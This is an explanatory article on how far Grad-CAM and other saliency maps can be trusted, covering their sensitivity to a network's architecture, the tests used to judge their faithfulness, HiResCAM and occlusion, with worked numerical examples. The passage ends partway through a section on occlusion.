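# How far can Grad-CAM and other saliency maps be trusted? Sensitivity to architecture and preprocessing, and tests of faithfulness

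## What does a saliency map claim about an image classifier?

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that is meant to show how much it mattered to one output of a model. Software usually displays the scores as colours over the image, often from blue for low to red for high, so many authors call the map a heatmap. People want such maps because a classifier returns an answer such as "boat, 97%", and the millions of learned numbers behind that answer mean nothing to a human reader. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most widely used methods for making them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Grad-CAM* as a way to explain a trained network's output without altering or retraining the network.

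### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class. In a convolutional network, each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. A filter is a small array of learned weights that gives a high value wherever the input matches its pattern. The grid of values that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map, and each feature map is one channel of the layer's output. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier ones as input and respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Their feature maps are also coarser, because the network merges neighbouring values between layers. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 2014 network used in many of the older experiments, produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells each.

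Next, the layers of the classifier head turn the last feature maps into class scores. A class score, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "boat" can therefore rise just because the score for "aeroplane" fell. Grad-CAM starts from the class score, before softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other scores.

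The gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else at the same stage is held fixed. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. The same backward calculation also gives gradients with respect to pixels or feature maps, so Grad-CAM takes little computation. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

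A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through layers of attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others. In ViT-B/16, a common version, the patches form a 14 × 14 grid, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) accordingly scores and masks its images patch by patch. Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer by treating the tokens as the cells of the feature maps, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explain in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Some researchers display the attention weights themselves as a saliency map, but those weights show only part of how information moves through the network.

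### How Grad-CAM computes its map

The user picks a class *c* and a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to class-specific patterns and its grid still preserves position, which fully connected layers after it lose. The network then processes the image once, and the software stores the class score $y^c$ and the layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$ A backward pass gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages those gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which leaves one weight per channel:

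$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive weight means that the class score would rise if feature map *k* grew a little, averaged over positions. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero by a function called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 cells, and the averaged gradients for "boat" are 0.4 for one and −0.2 for the other.

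| Cell | Feature map 1 (weight 0.4) | Feature map 2 (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bottom-left cell counts against "boat" more heavily than the bottom-right cell counts for it, but the ReLU sets it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that support the class, and they found that without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. A blank area in a Grad-CAM map therefore means "no net support for this class", which is a weaker statement than "no influence".

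The last step, displaying the map, also affects what a reader sees. The 14 × 14 grid has to be enlarged to the size of the image. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a typical recipe for a 224 × 224 image: apply ReLU, enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation (which fills in pixels by blending the nearest cells), and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The smooth outlines of a Grad-CAM blob come from the interpolation. The rescaling turns the example's 2.0 and 0.6 into 1 and 0.3, and it would do the same to 0.002 and 0.0006, so the colours rank places within one image but don't show how strong the evidence was. The interface for *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a system that drafts reports on X-rays of bones and joints, instead lays a blue-to-red map over each radiograph with an opacity that depends on the predicted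 probability of a fracture, and shows no colour when that probability is below 0.50. How faint a patch looks there depends on this probability as well as on the saliency of the spot.

For one kind of classifier head the formulas have an exact meaning. If the head averages each feature map over its cells and adds up the averages with weights $w_k^c$, the sums can change places:

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

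The bracket holds one value per cell, and the average of those values is the class score, apart from any constant that the head adds. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, displays this bracket, and Grad-CAM before its ReLU gives the same map up to a constant factor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision, because it only breaks the class score down by cell. With other heads, the gradient varies from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages out that variation, so it can highlight places that did not contribute to the score.

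Grad-CAM is one of many saliency methods. Input gradients score each pixel by how steeply the class score changes with that pixel's value. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from an uninformative image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiply the result by the difference between the two images. Masking methods such as RISE hide random parts of the image many times and give high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. These methods can disagree about the same image and network. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine users for *Saliency Cards*, including researchers, radiologists and computational biologists, and found that they tended to pick a method because it was popular or familiar.

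### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heatmaps as claims about which parts of an input were more relevant to a model's decision. The paper is about language models, but the idea applies equally well to images, and it is useful because a claim can be false. A Grad-CAM map for "boat" amounts to the claim that, in this image, the coloured regions supported the network's score for "boat" more than the rest did. The map doesn't show whether the network's answer is right, or whether the network relied on colour, texture or shape within a region.

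A saliency map's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what influenced the model's output, while plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a person would expect to matter. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, which looks like a mistake to someone who expects it to highlight the hull. Someone who selects maps by eye will therefore keep a plausible but unfaithful map that highlights the hull, and discard the only sign that the network will fail on a boat in a dry dock.

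Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two models on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs: a deep neural network and a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image details without a neural network. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model, step by step, to divide its output among the inputs. For boats, the network's maps followed the silhouette of the vessel, while the Fisher-vector maps fell on the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher-vector model classified it as an aeroplane, while the network's map still showed positive evidence along the outline of the wreck. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had already compared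 the relevance outside and inside the object's bounding box, and found that the Fisher-vector model relied especially heavily on context for boats and aeroplanes.

*Separate and Conquer* (2024), a paper on training networks to outline objects from image labels alone, reports that the class activation maps of earlier methods often highlighted water for boats and railroad for trains. The paper describes these activations as false, which is right if the map is meant to outline the boat. But the same map may correctly show which parts of the image raised the score for "boat".

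Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a map matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also rule out boxes and labels drawn by people, because these record what a model *should* have used. Even a map that helps its users may be unfaithful. For example, they imagine a heatmap over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would quickly learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is marked, and would make better decisions, even though the map bears no relation to how the model reached its answer.

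A saliency map can't be expected to be perfectly faithful, because one score per region cannot show that a mast and a hull counted only in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, so they want faithfulness measured by degree. Boggust and colleagues argue that the term "faithfulness" is too broad, because the same method often passes one test of it and fails another. Anyone who reads a map as evidence about the network still needs it to be faithful, but the criticism of loose usage is fair, and testers must specify which kind of influence their test measures.

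### Who relies on saliency maps

Developers use saliency maps for debugging. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. The network did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on their test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor pictures in the training set showed men, while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps gave them reason to suspect a gender bias, but the evidence for it came from counting the images and retraining the network.

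In medical imaging, the map is more often used alone. Chapagai and colleagues write that hospitals are interested in it because they hope a reader who sees a heatmap beside a prediction will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found visual maps in 163 of 305 studies that explained a model after training. The main motive it reports is to highlight the regions that influence the network and align them with the radiologist's reasoning. The first aim is faithfulness and the second is plausibility, and one map may not serve both. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and counted 76 uses of explanation methods, 36 of them Grad-CAM. Fifty-six of the studies checked whether the explanation fell in an anatomically sensible place, mostly by eye, but none of the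 61 tested faithfulness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) found that Grad-CAM and its variants were also the most common family of methods for three-dimensional scans, and that quantitative evaluation of the maps was rare.

Auditors are a third possible audience. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a whitepaper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), accepts that explanation methods help researchers and developers, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably to assess AI products.

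### Why two maps may differ

Two networks' saliency maps of the same image may differ because the networks use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. They may also differ because the method represents the same evidence differently, which is a fault in the method. The maps alone don't show which is the cause.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a Fisher-vector model and a neural network used different evidence to recognise horses, and confirmed this without relying on the maps. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carried a copyright tag near the bottom edge. The Fisher-vector model's maps for "horse" concentrated on the tag, while the network's concentrated on the horse and rider. When the researchers cut the tag out of a picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the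 tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Yet the two models had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.5% for the Fisher-vector model and 81.6% for the network. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Similar accuracy on a test set falls far short of meeting that condition, because the models can still give different predictions for the same image.

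The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a surprising map reflects the classifier or the saliency method when nobody has found a giveaway such as a tag in the image. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same radiographs, and the two performed about equally well. On 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The lower figure could mean that the transformer more often used evidence from elsewhere in the image, or that Grad-CAM represents the transformer less faithfully. The researchers also applied LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image, and SHAP, which divides credit among regions by a rule from game theory. They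 then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. On the transformer, Grad-CAM's values for this measure correlated with those of LIME and SHAP at only 0.08 to 0.22, while LIME's and SHAP's values correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62.

Here all three methods were applied to the same network and images, so the evidence behind each prediction was the same and the disagreement can only come from the methods. Chapagai and colleagues judged Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer, using LIME and SHAP as their reference. That is reasonable, but agreement between methods is a poor way to tell which one is right. On the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, at 0.66 to 0.79, and LIME was the outlier, so a majority vote would have rejected LIME on that network and Grad-CAM on the transformer.

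## When does Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use?

Comparing saliency methods with one another cannot show which is right, but some of Grad-CAM's mistakes follow from how it is calculated. They arise because Grad-CAM replaces the gradients within each feature map with their average. Whether this averaging causes mistakes depends mostly on the classifier head.

### What the averaging removes

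Take a network whose last convolutional layer has a single feature map *A* of 2 × 2 cells, and whose head multiplies each cell by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 4×0 + 0×1 + 0×1 + 2×2 = 4, and all of it comes from the bottom-right cell. The top-left cell holds the largest value in the feature map, but the head multiplies it by zero. Since the head is linear, the gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by 1. The saliency map is therefore the same as the feature map, and its brightest cell is the top left, which contributed nothing to the score.

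Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this error to the averaging and proposed leaving it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives 4 in the bottom-right cell and 0 everywhere else.

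To see what Grad-CAM loses in general, write each gradient as the channel's average $\alpha_k^c$ plus a deviation $d^k_{ij}$ from it. Then

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}+\sum_k d^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The first sum is Grad-CAM before its ReLU, and the second is what the averaging discards. In the example, the second sum is −4 in the top-left cell and +2 in the bottom-right one. The error is largest where a feature map is strong and the head treats that place differently from the rest of the grid. As Draelos and Carin point out, within one channel Grad-CAM can only keep the feature map's pattern or invert it. It therefore cannot show that the head used a feature in one corner and ignored it in another.

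*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss geometrically. Averaging projects each channel's gradients onto a pattern with the same value in every cell. The paper judges a set of weights by how well it predicts the change in the class score when the feature maps change slightly. Raising the top-left cell of the example from 4 to 5 leaves the score at 4, but Grad-CAM's weight of 1 predicts a rise to 5. The paper proves that, for changes of a given size, Grad-CAM's worst-case error is never smaller than that of the best weights built from one spatial pattern shared by all channels. The two errors are equal only if the uniform pattern is the best one. This should matter most for small targets. If the gradients for a tumour are large in two or three cells, averaging spreads them over the healthy tissue around it.

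### Heads that make the averaging harmless

The error vanishes if all the gradients within a channel are equal, and one very common head makes them so: the one for which Grad-CAM reproduces the older class activation map (CAM). Such a head averages each feature map over its $Z$ cells (global average pooling) before a single linear layer, so every cell of a channel has the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}\ \text{ for every cell } (i,j)$$

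Averaging *Z* equal gradients leaves their value unchanged, so $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$. HiResCAM therefore gives the same map as Grad-CAM before its ReLU, and the same map as CAM once the maps are rescaled for display. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this head. Cai (2025) derives the same equality using game theory in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. On a standard ResNet, averaging the gradients therefore cannot make Grad-CAM highlight a cell of the last grid that the network did not use.

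The proof covers only the feature maps that feed directly into the pooling. At an earlier layer, the gradients pass back through more convolutions and activation functions and differ from cell to cell. A single step between the layer and the pooling is enough to cause this. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the deepest convolutional layer of two EfficientNets, which also end in pooling and one linear layer. The maps differed, probably because EfficientNet applies a nonlinear activation function between its last convolution and the pooling. So two programs can draw different Grad-CAM maps from "the last convolutional layer" of the same network if one uses the values before the final activation and the other uses the values after it.

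### What HiResCAM guarantees

Suppose the head is one linear layer with no pooling, as in the 2 × 2 example. Each cell of each channel has its own weight, and the gradient equals that weight, so

$$\sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}=y^c-b^c$$

Each cell of the map holds exactly what it contributed to the class score, so the cells add up to the score minus the constant $b^c$ that the head adds. A cell that the head ignores gets zero. Cai shows that these values are also the cells' Shapley values. A cell's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the cells could be included. In a linear head, a cell adds the same amount in any order, so that amount is its Shapley value. For other heads, the map matches the Shapley values only if a linear approximation replaces the head.

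Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, used the fact that a HiResCAM map adds up to the prediction score. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which nearly all the waterbirds appear by water and the landbirds on land, and split the map into bird and background. The background accounted for 46% of the score on average, and accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the backgrounds no longer matched the birds, which confirmed that the network relied on the background. They write that Grad-CAM maps lack this additive property. That is true in general (the Grad-CAM map in the 2 × 2 example adds up to 6, but the score is 4), but on an ordinary ResNet-50 the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are the same before the ReLU.

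Their paper also points out that the guarantee applies to the class score, not the probability. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same grid of values to every class's HiResCAM map. If a patch of sky adds 3 to the score of every class, it will be bright in the map for "boat" even though it did not make "boat" more probable. Setpal and Liu therefore subtract the map of a rival class, which removes the sky. HiResCAM is still correct about the score, but explaining why the network preferred one class to another requires the difference between two maps.

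Draelos and Carin acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when the head has several linear layers, as in VGG-16. The layers have ReLUs between them, so a cell's effect depends on the values of other cells. For example, if two cells hold 4 and 2 and the head computes ReLU(4 + 2 − 3) = 3, both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns the cells 4 and 2, which add up to twice the score. Setting the first cell to zero would lower the score by 3, not 4. HiResCAM still ranks the two cells correctly here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in a large head.

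Averaging also has a defence. Cai notes that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanishingly small, while the feature maps reliably preserve the image's layout, so relying on the feature maps may trade some accuracy for stability. This could apply to a head with many layers, but in a head with one layer the gradients are the weights the network multiplied by, so a smoothed version of them describes a different network.

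As a compromise, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues keep only a few of the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients. On brain scans, the share of the saliency that fell inside the tumour was 2.19 times what a uniform map would give, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM at the same layer. Yet the strongest pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the gradients' sum of squares, and the first five together for 63–69%. By their own measure, HiResCAM has zero error and their method does not. They acknowledge that their method gives up some fidelity for a more concentrated map, so its better overlap with tumours is not evidence that it is more faithful.

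### How far the maps differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin measured the averaging error on PASCAL VOC 2012. The error can't be measured on ordinary versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, because their pooling makes the two methods agree. They therefore replaced the end of each network with a convolutional layer of 512 channels and one linear layer, without pooling, and trained the altered networks on 7,087 photographs labelled only with the objects they contain. For each of the 20 classes, they computed the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the saliency map and the locations the network used.

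For Grad-CAM the distance ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the altered DenseNet, and from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the altered ResNet. For HiResCAM it was always 0, which follows from the proof that its map is identical to the locations used, since the experiment takes those locations as its reference. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's error was not negligible for any class on networks trained on real photographs.

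People tended to prefer Grad-CAM's map, despite its error. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 pairs of an image and a class, in random order and without naming the methods. The workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements from 42 workers. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight smoother for all 20 classes, bigger for 16, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of judgements and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, although Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of whether an explanation is correct.

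This gap between plausibility and faithfulness has a known cause. In one example from the HiResCAM paper, Grad-CAM highlighted a potted plant and little else, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene. The error can also make a sound network look faulty. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor relying on Grad-CAM could have rejected the network for using the wrong organ.

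### From grid cells to pixels

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last grid, but the reader sees a map over pixels. Enlarging the map places each cell's value over the patch of image beneath it, although the cell may depend on a much wider area. The pixels that can affect a cell are its receptive field, which grows with every convolution. The *receptive field* software library, which accompanies the 2019 article *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives a width of 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, while neighbouring cells are only 32 pixels apart. So in a 224-pixel image, every pixel can affect every cell of the last grid.

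*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that usually only a fraction of a cell's receptive field has much influence on it, and that this influence falls off from the center roughly like a Gaussian bell curve. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore enlarges the map by drawing each cell as a Gaussian blob. The usual bilinear method blends only adjacent cells, so it doesn't show the more distant pixels that influence a cell.

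For some networks, a bell curve of fixed size is still too simple a description of the image area that affects a cell. *FAME* (2026) traced individual cells of ResNet-101 back to the image and found that these areas differed in size and coverage, and that some cells used context from large parts of the picture. In a shallower face recognition network, the areas were more local and stayed in place. The tracing relied on the paper's own attribution method, so its outlines could contain errors too. In the worst case described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the saliency map leaves the pixel responsible for the prediction entirely unmarked, because that pixel affected the score through a cell that lies over another part of the image. The book also shows that the pattern of the receptive field can appear in the map. On DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular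 intervals, CAM produces a checkerboard even when the image has one object in one place.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose class scores cannot depend on the bottom 24% of the image, so part of the correct saliency map is known in advance. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, so that a 14 × 14 grid of cells fed into the first fully connected layer. They then set all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to zero and kept them at zero while training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Cells in the top five rows still draw on pixels further down, so the unused region is smaller than nine-fourteenths of the image. They traced the convolutions back and found that it covers the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows.

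The blinded network still classified images reasonably well. Its first answer was right for 66.5% of validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without the blinding. The researchers tested it on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they pasted together strips of two ImageNet photographs. For the second, STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another. They scored each saliency map by taking the square root of the summed squares of its values in the blind part and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%, because the blind part covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

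| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Blind part, STACK-MIX | Blind part, STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by the feature map | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Effect of masking the image with each feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
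| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when a feature map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised for each image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

A faithful map would score zero. Grad-CAM's score is less than half that of a uniform map, so it carried some information about which parts of the image the network used, but it still coloured an animal that could not affect the network's output. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which use no gradients, marked the blind part almost as strongly as Grad-CAM did. The fault therefore lies in giving each channel a single weight for the whole grid, however the method computes it. If the filter for fur responds in both halves of the picture but the head uses it only in the upper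 half, one weight must colour both animals or neither.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, which ignores the lower half of its feature maps. With more than 20 random filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random weights the sum in an ignored cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average is positive because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The theorem does confirm that Grad-CAM does not always leave ignored cells blank.

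HiResCAM's zeros follow from its formula, even though the head of VGG-16 has several layers, because the gradient is exactly zero in the nine disconnected rows. But the enlarged HiResCAM map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and only the bottom 24% was unable to affect the score. The 82 pixel rows in between, more than a third of the image, could affect the score but got no colour. Their influence reached the head through cells higher up, and HiResCAM displayed it there. The researchers did not measure how strong that influence was, and it probably faded with distance. Even so, a blank area in a HiResCAM map means only that the cells over it contributed nothing, and the pixels there may still have affected the score.

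### When the gradient is close to zero

Grad-CAM can also miss places that the network did use. A class score sometimes stops responding to a feature that is already strongly present, so the gradient falls towards zero. This is called saturation. For example, suppose a head with two linear layers computes 5 − ReLU(5 − *a* − *b*), and cells *a* and *b* both equal 5. The score is 5, and a small change to either cell doesn't change it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are blank, even though the score depends on these cells and would fall to zero if both did.

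Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) try to fix this in *Expected Grad-CAM* by using gradients from more than one point. Their method draws reference images from a dataset and blends each with the original image in random proportions. It then calculates gradients for the blends, where the score may still respond to changes, and multiplies them by a term for the difference between the image and the reference. It smooths the results with random noise and averages them to get each channel's weight. In the example, a blend in which *a* and *b* both hold 1 has gradients of 1, so the cells would no longer be blank.

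They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with insertion curves, which plot the model's output as the regions of an image return in order of saliency. A larger area under the curve is better. On VGG-16 the area rose from 0.60 for Grad-CAM to 0.65. On AlexNet, another older network with several linear layers in its head, it rose from 0.50 to 0.52, and on ResNet-50 from 0.86 to 0.87. The algebra would lead us to expect a small gain on ResNet-50, because the network has only one linear layer after its pooling. The gradient of the class score with respect to the last feature maps is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ for every image and cannot saturate.

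Buono and colleagues tested for saturation by brightening images step by step from black. They found that the networks' outputs levelled off early, as did the pattern of values in the layer that Grad-CAM uses. The levelling-off inside that layer is irrelevant to Grad-CAM, because its gradients run from the class score back to the layer and no further. Saturation can shrink these gradients only if it occurs in the head, the part of the network after that layer.

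In the same comparison, HiResCAM matched Grad-CAM to two decimals on ResNet-50, as the proof for pooled heads implies. On VGG-16, where it has no guarantee, HiResCAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.57 against 0.60) but better on infidelity (5.73 against 8.12, where lower is better). Infidelity compares the change that a map predicts with the actual change when the image is disturbed. So for heads with several layers, the tests don't show that removing the average is always an improvement.

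Expected Grad-CAM calculates each channel's weight more carefully, but it still averages over the grid, so each channel has the same weight in every cell. In the 2 × 2 example at the start, any positive weight would leave the unused top-left cell twice as bright as the cell that produced the entire score.

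## What does covering part of an image show about its importance?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues knew which pixels could not affect their network's scores because they had cut the connections themselves. With an ordinary network, the most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it, run the network again and measure how far the output falls. This change is called the region's occlusion sensitivity. A map of these changes is itself a saliency map, and researchers also use it as a standard for judging Grad-CAM.

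### Sliding a patch over the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square and recorded the network's probability for the correct class. They then moved the square and repeated the measurement across the whole image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula for a patch *p*, which in simpler notation is

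$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the full image and $f(x_{\setminus p})$ is the output with the patch covered. A positive value means the patch supported the class, and a negative value means covering the patch raised the output. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that these negative patches may contain objects from other, confusing classes.

Zeiler and Fergus showed the results for three photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability depended most on a wheel. In a scene with several objects, the most active feature map responded to people's faces, but the probability fell most when the square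 covered a dog. Three photographs can't establish what the network relied on in general, but they do show that a strongly active feature map may have little influence on the prediction, which is why Grad-CAM's weights matter so much.

The map depends on whether $f$ is a probability or a class score. Suppose "boat" has a score of 12 and its only rival has 2. If covering the hull lowers the score for "boat" by 4, to 8, the probability falls by only about 0.002, from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Zeiler and Fergus used the probability, while Selvaraju and colleagues used the score.

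### Patch size, stride and cost

The stride is the number of pixels the patch moves at each step. For a square image *n* pixels wide, a patch *k* pixels wide and a stride of *s*, the network has to process

$$\left(\left\lfloor\frac{n-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1\right)^2$$

covered images, plus the original. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, slid a 64-pixel patch over 224-pixel images with a stride of 8, which takes 21² = 441 forward passes. A stride of 1 would take 25,921. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured an average of 11.0 seconds per image for occlusion and 0.027 seconds for Grad-CAM across eight networks.

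Moving the patch in larger steps (a larger stride) saves time but gives a coarser map. Suppose only one cell in a row affects the score, and covering it lowers the score by 6 points. A patch three cells wide moves along the row one cell at a time, and each cell receives the average fall in score over all the patches that contained it. The cell that matters receives 6, the cells next to it receive 4, and the cells after those receive 2, so the map shows a smooth blob five cells wide. With a stride of three cells, the patches no longer overlap, and the map shows a flat block of three cells with 6 each. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) also averages the results of overlapping windows, each 5 × 5.

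The patch size also changes which parts seem to matter. A small patch may hide one spoke of a wheel and leave enough for the network to recognise the wheel, while a large patch hides the whole wheel and whatever is beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. This preference is based on how the map looks, so it doesn't show that 35 pixels is the right size for measuring influence.

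### Two regions that act together

Covering one patch at a time gives misleading results when a network's output depends on a combination of regions. The table gives the outputs of three imaginary networks that respond only to regions A and B.

| Visible regions | Effects add up | Either region suffices | Both regions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 10 | 0 |
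| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fall when A alone is covered** | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Fall when B alone is covered** | 4 | 0 | 10 |

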